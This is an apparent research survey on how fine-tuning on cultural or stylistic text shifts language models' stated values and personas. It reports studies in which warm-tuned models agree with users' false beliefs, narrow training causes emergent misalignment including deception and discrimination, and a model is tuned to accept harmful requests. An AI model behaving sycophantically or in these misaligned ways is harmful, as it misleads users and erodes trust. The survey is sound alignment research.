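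The model argued each dilemma from five ethical positions, such as utilitarianism and Kant's ethics, and wrote eight answers for each. It then compared its answers in pairs, and training made answers like the winners more probable. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained another copy the same way on generated dilemmas with no literary source, to find out whether the novels mattered.

The study compared answers from the first and second passes through the dilemmas on 101 features of layout, grammar and stance. The model trained on the novels' dilemmas became more prescriptive. It used "because" and "although" less, and its use of "must" and "should" rose by about one standard deviation. The rise was almost the same in the model trained on generated dilemmas. Of the features that shifted significantly with the novels, 69 per cent also shifted with the generated dilemmas, and the typical shift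 was 92 per cent as large.

The literary source therefore cannot explain most of the new register. The reward can, because answers with more words like "must" and "should" tended to win the comparisons, and no other feature was more strongly linked to winning. Across all the features, those that the reward favoured tended to increase. Since the reward came from the model's own judgements, training reinforced a preference the model already had.

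This result applies only partly to cultural fine-tuning, because the training rewarded the model's own arguments, whereas fine-tuning on the novels would have trained it to predict the novelists' sentences. Each version also had only one training run. Still, if a Confucian association trained its model this way on dilemmas from the classics, it might attribute the model's sternness to the classics when it came from the reward.

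The register was also largely independent of the ethical position, with 86 per cent of the features moving in the same direction across all five positions. The model even used Kantian vocabulary less often when arguing as a Kantian, down from 21.9 to 18.9 words per thousand. A model may therefore say "must" more often without having adopted an ethics of duty.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues then tested whether the firmer answers were better moral judgements. On ambiguous dilemmas, the untrained model reversed its verdict in 14.3 per cent of cases when they swapped the order of the options. The trained model did so in only 6.6 per cent. Its advice on everyday problems also became much more direct. But three other measures did not improve:

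- When the same quarrel was told from each side, the model agreed with whoever was telling it almost as often as before (44.0 per cent, from 45.3).
- It accepted the way a user had framed a problem more often (7.5 per cent, from 5.2).
- It matched fables to their morals less accurately (53.4 per cent, from 56.5).

The model trained on generated dilemmas was about as consistent as the model trained on the novels when the options were swapped, but it sided with the narrator 4.6 points more often. That difference might reflect the source of the dilemmas or chance in the single runs. In either case, more consistent verdicts were not evidence of better moral judgement. The same caution applies when a model fine-tuned on cultural text keeps its answers after the options are reordered, since a decisive style can produce this stability by itself.

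### Warm and cold versions of the same replies

Changing a model's tone can also change which claims it endorses. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer tone. They told it to preserve the meaning and the facts, then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

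On questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. When the user also stated a false belief, the gap was 11 points. In one example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model sympathises and agrees.

To separate the effect of warmth from that of further training, Ibrahim and colleagues rewrote the same replies in a cold style that was direct, concise and neutral, and fine-tuned three of the five models on them. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models. Neither rewriting the replies nor fine-tuning on these conversations therefore reduced accuracy by itself. This also eases Arora and colleagues' concern that a model used to rewrite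 text passes on its own values.

The control is less exact for GPT-4o than for the other two models, which were trained with identical settings for both styles. Ibrahim and colleagues had to train the cold version of GPT-4o with a smaller learning-rate multiplier than the warm one (0.1 instead of 0.25) because its training was unstable. Some of the difference between the two GPT-4o versions might therefore come from how strongly each was trained.

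Neither shorter replies nor a general loss of ability explains most of the gap. The warm models wrote shorter replies, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors, but adjusting for length only reduced the gap from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Scores on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics were also mostly unchanged, apart from an 8.6-point drop for the smallest model on the knowledge test.

It is less clear that only the style of the replies changed. Ibrahim and colleagues defined warm language to include empathy, inclusive pronouns, informal wording and validation of the user. Telling someone they are right to be worried is warm, but it also judges the worry to be justified. The researchers compared 50 of the rewritten messages with the originals. This would catch frequent factual errors but might miss a slight increase in agreement with users across the whole set. They also acknowledge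 that the warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth.

Another possible explanation is that a warm tone brings with it the persona of a friend who avoids contradicting people. Instructing three of the original models to be warm, without any training, had similar effects, though smaller and less consistent. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models could learn to link warmth with avoiding contradiction from human conversation, where kindness and honesty sometimes conflict. If so, the archaic, deferential language of a pupil addressing a master could make a Confucian model less willing to correct users, even if the pupil in the text never endorses a false claim.

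The main tests measured accuracy, not values, although Ibrahim and colleagues also report early evidence that warm models affirm users too readily when giving personal advice. The results still undermine the assumption that a change of style is harmless. A developer who shows that fine-tuning changed only a model's tone would still need to check how the model responds when a user is wrong.

### Popular and unpopular tastes

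The last design keeps the manner of expression fixed and changes the preference. In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on conversations in which a user asks an open question about taste and the model states an unpopular preference. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow task makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers first found it in models trained to write insecure code. Woodruff's model gave misaligned answers to 15.9 per cent of the questions from that earlier research, although its training text contained no harmful advice.

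*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes popular and unpopular training sets of this kind. They cover visual art, music, colours, architecture and atmosphere, in settings such as casual conversation and diary entries, with opinions from mild to controversial. Woodruff's control set likewise expressed popular preferences in the same contexts and with the same force as the unpopular set. Models trained on the control set gave notably fewer misaligned answers. The result also held with longer replies, with milder opinions, and with another model, Qwen2.5 32B. Therefore, neither expressing preferences nor using forceful language can explain the gap between the two conditions.

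Woodruff concludes that the unpopularity of the preferences is the cause, but the way they were chosen could also explain the result. Woodruff had noticed that models already misaligned by other training expressed certain unpopular preferences, and used some of these to build the new training set. They may be signs of a particular character, in which case unpopular preferences that misaligned models do not share might have little effect. Testing such preferences would separate the two explanations.

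Popular tastes are also closer to what a chat model would say anyway, so training on them probably changes its parameters less. Another control with surprising but well-regarded preferences would show how much of the effect comes from the model having more to learn.

One reader of Woodruff's note suggested that the model might be learning to write as someone who enjoys flouting social norms, and proposed training on unpopular tastes expressed with embarrassment. If text from embarrassed fans of unpopular music produced less misalignment than text from defiant fans, the persona would matter more than the taste. Another reader pointed out that the misaligned answers might be unpopular opinions rather than malicious ones. Testing this would require questions on which the ethical answer is unpopular.

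The size of the effect is uncertain too. In *Position*, a paper calling for stronger evidence in misalignment research, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned on an aesthetic-preference dataset and found that 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9 per cent) were misaligned. Nearly a quarter of the 1,200 answers they generated were too incoherent to count. Differences in the model, the judge and the training could all help explain why this figure differs from Woodruff's.

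A single rate of misaligned answers also gives little information about how a model's behaviour has changed. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Among pairs of fine-tunes with identical rates on the eight questions most researchers use, 68 per cent differed substantially on at least one behaviour. Fine-tuning on two of the datasets produced a rate of zero on those questions but still increased discrimination or deception.

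Domingues and colleagues also trained controls on the same prompts with good answers, and these showed almost no misalignment, which fits Woodruff's finding that the content of the answers matters. But the effect varied widely between models. On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible behaviour, the average change ranged from 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B. Domingues and colleagues suspect that LoRA could alter too little of the Qwen model's unusual architecture to change its behaviour much. A null result from a cultural fine-tune could have the same cause, so researchers who find no change in stated values should first check that their training method can change that model's behaviour at all.

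## Cultural details without stated values, and style without a worldview

Woodruff's model gave harmful answers after training on text that expressed nothing worse than unpopular tastes, and one suggested explanation was that it had learned to write as a certain kind of person. Cultural text may similarly lead a model to take on a character whose opinions the text never states. This change of persona is a third possibility, besides a change in values or only in style. Conversely, a model can learn how people of another period wrote but keep its modern assumptions.

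### Bird names, cities and dishes

In *Weird Generalization* (December 2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which a user asks for a species of bird and the model gives a name used in the nineteenth century but not today. The model then behaved as if it were the nineteenth century, even on subjects unrelated to birds. When asked how many states the United States has, it said 38, which was correct between 1876 and 1889. It also cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

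An old name for a bird still refers to the same bird, so the training text was unusual only in its style. Even so, the model's picture of the world changed. Word frequency cannot explain this, because nothing in a list of birds would make the number 38 more likely than 50.

In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained the model to use the German names of cities that were once in Germany and are now in Poland or Czechia. It then behaved as if it were in Germany sometime between the 1920s and the 1940s. The bird names and the city names led to different periods, so neither further training nor a general habit of using outdated names can explain which period the model adopted.

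In the experiment closest to training on a cultural corpus, Betley and colleagues trained the model to name only Israeli dishes when a user asked for a dish, and it began to give partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. Using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can label, they found that training had strengthened features related to Israel in general but not those related to Israeli food. This fits the idea that the model had taken on the persona of a partisan Israeli. It also fits a simpler explanation, that training made the whole topic of Israel more active and friendly associations came with it. Asking the model who it is and where it lives could help separate these explanations.

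These results make control corpora harder to design. Suppose researchers create a control without values by removing every moral judgement from the Confucian commentaries and keeping only the descriptions of caps, mourning clothes and banquet seating. If these details lead the model to write as a Confucian official, its obedience score could still rise, and a two-by-two experiment would count the rise as an effect of register.

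### Why the model would learn a century and not a list of birds

Betley and colleagues explain the bird-name result as a rough form of Bayesian inference, in which training favours whichever persona best accounts for the examples.

1. The training answers are much more probable from a nineteenth-century speaker than from a modern assistant.
2. They are just as probable from a speaker who belongs to the nineteenth century only when naming birds.
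3. Before training, the model leans towards the general nineteenth-century persona over the bird-only one, because it is simpler.
4. The model therefore ends up with the general persona.

Let D be the training data, M the modern assistant, N the general nineteenth-century persona and B the bird-only persona. The first two steps say that

P(D | N) ≫ P(D | M) and P(D | B) = P(D | N)

An invented example shows how one-sided the evidence against the modern assistant is. If a modern assistant would give an archaic name one time in 100 and a nineteenth-century speaker one time in two, each example favours the old speaker by a factor of 50. Over 208 examples, the factor is 50²⁰⁸, a number with more than 350 digits. But the same examples do nothing to separate N from B, because Bayes' rule gives

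P(N | D) / P(B | D) = [P(D | N) / P(D | B)] × [P(N) / P(B)] = P(N) / P(B)

Training doesn't change the odds between the two old personas, so the whole explanation depends on the claim that the general persona was more probable to begin with.

Betley and colleagues give three reasons to believe this. First, Turner and colleagues (2025) found, using malicious medical advice, that a model needed larger parameter changes to learn a narrow form of misbehaviour than to learn a broad form equally well, though Betley and colleagues did not apply that test to the bird names. Second, they suggest that GPT-4.1's pretraining text contains many nineteenth-century speakers and none who are old-fashioned only about birds, so the model should represent nineteenth-century speakers better. Third, they trained a LoRA add-on for only three passes over 208 examples, so it probably had to work with representations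 that already existed. They call these ideas speculation and note that explaining a result afterwards is different from predicting what a new dataset will do.

Other research supports the assumption that personas exist in a model before fine-tuning. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that researchers can add to make the model show more of a trait (activation steering). In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), vectors taken from early stages of pretraining still steered the finished chat model. Historical periods may not work the same way as traits, however. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) list two rival explanations for such results, ordinary learning from the data and the geometry of a model's internal representations. They note that researchers have had too few examples to test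 the explanations against each other.

The Bayesian account makes a testable prediction. If researchers add examples in which a user asks how many states there are and the model answers 50, only the persona that is old-fashioned only about birds would give both kinds of answer. A modest number of such examples should therefore confine the old-fashioned behaviour to birds. If the behaviour spread anyway, that would be evidence against the account. A Confucian association could use the same method to keep its model up to date on medicine while training it on the classics.

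Training text can also affect the assistant when the assistant never speaks in it. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that after models were fine-tuned on third-person stories about human characters, the assistant's replies showed those characters' traits and behaviours. According to the paper, this suggests that the representations a model uses for human characters overlap with those it uses for the assistant. Fine-tuning on folktales about dutiful sons might therefore make an assistant more deferential, even if no tale says that sons should obey.

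### Religious habits without religious values

AtakanTekparmak adapted the idea behind the bird-name experiment to religion, to test whether learning what a devout person does would shift a model's values. Each religion had about 90 first-person training rows about diet, dress, prayer times, money and conduct. None of the rows contains a stated value or the religion's name. For example, the speaker might mention not eating pork or wearing a certain garment (both examples are invented).

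AtakanTekparmak trained 27 LoRA add-ons for Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, with three seeds for each of nine training sets. Six sets covered Buddhism, Christianity, Judaism, Islam, Hinduism and Sikhism, each in a particular form, such as Roman Catholic or Sunni. One set combined the religions, one was a secular control and one contained shuffled rows. Most cultural fine-tunes have weaker controls, and using three seeds is also unusual.

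The effect on moral judgement was small. On the commonsense-morality part of ETHICS, which tests whether a model can tell if the behaviour described in a short text is wrong, the Judaism add-ons scored 0.050 above the untouched model and the Islam add-ons 0.042 above it. AtakanTekparmak calls the direction consistent across seeds but the gains not robustly significant. Chance could easily produce this pattern. If none of the seven religious sets had any effect, each would still have a one-in-eight chance of scoring higher with all three seeds, and two or more would do so about one time in five. AtakanTekparmak also reports no scores for the secular or shuffled add-ons, which could have risen just as much. A higher score would mean closer agreement with the test's labels, which is not the same as a more Jewish or Muslim morality.

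The persona changed much more visibly. With six of the seven religious sets, the model stopped presenting itself as an AI and answered open questions about its outlook as a particular human believer, although the questions didn't mention a religion. The first-person rows may explain part of this, since a speaker who describes their own diet and clothing can hardly be a computer program. If the model also answered as a human with the secular add-ons, the first person would explain why it lost its AI identity, and religion would explain only which human it became.

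These results come from a model page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. AtakanTekparmak describes the work as a screening study that needs at least five seeds to confirm, and did not expect this kind of effect to replicate in models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters, as this one has. The results are a reason to run a larger experiment and to include questions about who is speaking.

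### A period's style with modern assumptions

Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) argue in *TIMECAPSULE* that modern language models can copy nineteenth-century diction while modern science, politics and ethics still shape what they write. They also say earlier research demonstrated that fine-tuning yields only "stylistic counterfeits" of historical thought, citing *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025). That paper does not use the phrase, and its findings are narrower.

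Underwood and colleagues asked models to continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, then used a classifier to estimate when each continuation was written. GPT-4o's continuations looked like twenty-first-century prose, even when its prompt included 20 examples from the period. After the researchers fine-tuned the smaller GPT-4o mini on about 2,000 pairs of passages and continuations, the estimated dates almost exactly matched those of real books.

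Expert readers were harder to fool. Underwood and colleagues chose 250 passages on subjects that people now see differently. One described beriberi, now known to be a vitamin deficiency, when many blamed a fungus. Others expressed attitudes such as the racial generalisations common in accounts of distant countries. For each question, the experts saw one answer from a period book and three by models, and had to pick the real one. They picked the book 56 per cent of the time, the fine-tuned model 30 per cent, GPT-4o 10 per cent and the untuned GPT-4o mini 4 per cent.

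Fine-tuning therefore brought the model closer to the period without making it convincing. But the readers could have recognised the real passage by its attitudes, its facts or its prose, so the test doesn't show that the model had the right style and the wrong worldview. The test also included no questions about values. When Underwood and colleagues first asked experts to judge single answers, the experts found it hard to say how ethnocentric an answer had to be to fit 1914, and they agreed only moderately.

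*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) scores style and substance separately. Its benchmark has 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930, and each question specifies a context, such as an American encyclopedia of 1897. Models fill gaps in passages, write short passages to suit a given author or publication, and answer questions of knowledge and inference. A language model compares the substance of each answer with real period answers. Two classifiers score the style, one for how well it fits the date and the other for whether it resembles human writing. All scores below run from 0 to 100.

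| Model | Filling gaps | Writing to fit a context | Knowledge and inference | Fit with the date | Resemblance to human writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 65.8 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 98.9 | 88.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 99.3 | 23.7 |
| talkie-1930, chat version | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 87.7 | 32.1 |

Fine-tuning made GPT-4.1's style fit the date almost perfectly, but the substance of its answers did not improve as much. Its score for writing to fit a context, the task that depends most on a period's attitudes, rose by 9.8 points, short of the 11-point difference that Underwood and colleagues consider significant. The model also became much worse at filling gaps. This may reflect a loss of skill rather than modern assumptions, since fine-tuning on prose has damaged other models' ability to follow a task. Even so, a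 researcher who measured only style would have reported a near-perfect imitation.

GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model that reasons before answering, did better on substance with instructions alone. The 2025 finding that prompting cannot reproduce a period's style no longer holds for such models. But Underwood and colleagues found that the newest models still exaggerate whatever differs most from modern norms. Their nineteenth-century characters say "thee" and "thou" where the setting doesn't call for it, and the women may become improbably pious. These errors come from a modern idea of the past, so a model can misrepresent a period's values by exaggerating them as well as by keeping its own.

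### Models trained only on old text

Leaving modern text out of pretraining is one way to keep modern assumptions out of a model. Grigorian and Yaghoobian built a small model, TimeCapsule, from texts published between 1800 and 1875. In its internal representations of words, "progress" lies near "empire", "dominion" and "missionary", while in a model trained on modern text it lies near "improvement" and "invention". This comes closer to showing a difference in worldview than any measure of style does. But the two models also differ in design, and associations between words are not stated views on whether empire is good. Grigorian and Yaghoobian did not fine-tune a modern model for comparison, so they have not tested their claim that fine-tuning cannot produce the same associations.

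Some of their other evidence may have a simpler explanation. When prompted about a computer, TimeCapsule described an enlarged lung full of pus. Grigorian and Yaghoobian attribute this to the Victorian use of calculation in medical statistics, but a small model trained partly on medical books might have drifted into medical prose.

The largest such model in early 2026 was talkie-1930, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe in *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They also trained a modern twin with the same architecture on web text. In *Chronologic*, Underwood and colleagues tested how much probability the base models gave to real period answers compared with wrong or anachronistic ones. When filling gaps, talkie-1930 chose the real answer 39.5 per cent of the time and its twin 18.2 per cent.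 On passages that had to fit a context, the figures were 24.9 and 13.6 per cent.

On the same test, fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 7B, a modern model, on period text raised its gap-filling accuracy from 8.6 to 36.2 per cent, almost as high as talkie-1930's. Its accuracy on passages written for a context rose only from 9.5 to 14.9 per cent, about a third of the way to talkie-1930's. Qwen's smaller size may account for some of the remaining gap, but the pattern fits the idea that fine-tuning teaches a period's wording more easily than its points of view.

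Old pretraining text does not guarantee an old persona either. Levine and colleagues found that talkie-1930 had some information about the Second World War and the division of Germany, because their filter had missed some later text. They turned the base model into a chat model using etiquette manuals, cookbooks and letter-writing guides, but they also used Claude models to judge its replies and generate practice conversations. After that training, a smaller version wrote in bulleted lists. Talkie-1930's persona is therefore partly that of a modern assistant.

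In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 240 people to interact with either talkie-1930 or GPT-5.5. Each participant predicted whether the model would call morally contested situations good, bad or neither. Participants assigned to talkie-1930 moved further than those assigned to GPT-5.5 from the common belief that people used to be more moral. Yakura and colleagues caution that this does not establish what people believed in 1930, and that no available model differs from talkie-1930 only in its cutoff date.

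### Testing for a persona

Fine-tuning could give the assistant a persona, change its style or change its own values. These explanations predict different answers to questions about topics other than values, as the table shows for the Confucian model.

| Test | Only style changed | The model adopted a persona | The assistant's values changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask who is speaking and what year it is | An AI in 2026, perhaps in solemn prose | A scholar of an earlier century | An AI in 2026 |
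| Restore the assistant role, then ask about parents | The original advice | Mostly the original advice | The new advice |
| Ask about eclipses, trains or taxes | Modern facts, perhaps in solemn prose | Answers suited to the scholar's time | Modern facts in ordinary prose |

#### Ask who is speaking

Ye and colleagues test for a nineteenth-century persona by asking questions such as what year it is, most of which do not mention the period. A second model uses a rubric to score each reply 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1 for how clearly it comes from someone living in the nineteenth century, so a merely quaint reply can score lower than one that calls the telegraph new. The researchers give the original model the same questions and count a change only if the fine-tuned model's score exceeds the upper end of the original's 95 per cent confidence interval.

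A model may have a persona and still say it is an AI, because instruction tuning heavily trains that reply. Indirect questions are therefore more informative. Researchers could ask the Confucian model what it ate today, how it travels or which recent event worries it.

#### Restore the assistant role

The simplest way to restore the role is to use a system prompt that identifies the model as an AI assistant and gives today's date. If the answers about parents return to normal, the new views probably depended on the persona. But *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a system prompt can hide a learned tendency without removing it. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B, with no system prompt, to accept harmful requests raised its acceptance rate from 0 to 100 per cent. A system prompt telling the fine-tuned model to refuse lowered the rate to 26.2 per cent. A prompt telling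 the original model to accept such requests raised its rate from 0 to 76.1 per cent.

A single prompt can therefore move answers far in either direction, whatever the model learned. Researchers should try several wordings and test each on the untouched model too. The role prompt should also avoid instructions about values, since "be fair to both generations" would by itself change the answers about parents. It also helps to ask the untouched model to answer as a Confucian scholar. If its answers match those of the fine-tuned model, training may have done little more than bring out a role the model could already play.

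The system prompt used during training also matters. Zhao and colleagues trained 120 models on four behaviours, including flattery and an artificial habit of mentioning goblins, each under one of 15 system prompts. The closer the prompt's persona was to the model's default assistant, the further the behaviour spread to other prompts. The correlation between the persona's distance from the default and the narrowness of the behaviour's spread was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. The effects of a corpus are therefore more likely to stay within a role if the model is trained under "You are a Confucian scholar" than if it is trained with no system prompt. None of the four behaviours was a moral view, so this remains to be tested for values.

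#### Ask about unrelated matters

How far a persona spreads depends strongly on how well the model learned it. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe or flattering answers in one domain, such as medicine, and measured how often the same behaviour appeared in others, such as cooking. Across models and training settings, the two rates followed roughly this line:

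Φ⁻¹(p_other) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_trained)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 90 per cent becomes about 1.28. The constants α and β depend on the pair of domains. With invented values of −0.5 for α and 0.8 for β, a model that shows the persona in 50 per cent of answers about parents would show it in 31 per cent of answers about taxes, and a model that shows it in 90 per cent of answers about parents would show it in 70 per cent of answers about taxes.

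Changing the LoRA rank or the weight decay, which limits how far parameters move, had little effect on the slope β for unsafe answers. Training only the last three layers lowered the slope for unsafe answers but not for flattery. Researchers who find no trace of a persona on unrelated questions should therefore check that the model learned it on the original subject. When comparing two corpora, they should use models that show the persona equally often on that subject.

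*We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a forum post, argues that the usual scoring of answers to unrelated questions counts some as broad changes when they are not. It proposes giving the judging model a description of the training data and telling it to exclude those answers. For the Confucian model, a mention of filial duty in an answer about inheritance tax could be a leftover from the training text, while advice based on imperial land law would be a sign of a persona.

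### Whether a persona's values count

Suppose the tests show that the Confucian model answers as a seventeenth-century scholar and recommends obedience in that role. There is disagreement about whether obedience has become one of the model's stated values.

One argument for counting it is that stated values are the positions a model gives when asked, and this model recommends obedience to anyone who asks in the ordinary way. Families will receive that advice whatever its origin. Another is that the ordinary assistant is also a persona. According to the persona selection model, which *Story Imprinting* attributes to Marks and colleagues (2026), pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. If a persona's values did not count, no chatbot would have any stated values to change. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026)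 defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. On this definition, someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends has the same values in both settings.

The counterargument is that the model may be portraying a view without holding it in any lasting way. If the bird-name model said the US had 50 states as soon as a prompt gave today's date, few people would say that its beliefs about geography had changed. The same standard should apply to its ethics. Even a persona that passes the usual checks for a changed value, such as giving the same answer when a question is reworded, may hold no settled position. Betley and colleagues allow that their nineteenth-century persona could be a collection of characters with nothing in common but the century. A slaveholder and an abolitionist would both have called the telegraph a great invention,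 so a model can give answers typical of the period without taking a side in its disputes. Such a collection of characters would not count as a persona under the definition in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*.

Much of the disagreement goes away once researchers specify which conditions they mean. If the model answers in a persona under the prompt used in deployment, that persona determines its stated values there, and it doesn't matter to users that another prompt would bring back the old answers. When the persona appears only on request, the model is only portraying it. Researchers can measure both cases and report them separately.

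The training data on Israeli dishes contained no politics, so the political opinions the model expressed after fine-tuning on it must have come from GPT-4.1's earlier training. Similarly, the scholar's views on obedience could come from what the web says about Confucian scholars, and the commentaries might only have identified the character. The values of the association's model would then really have changed, but towards a popular idea of its tradition, with the exaggerated piety that Underwood and colleagues found in invented Victorians.
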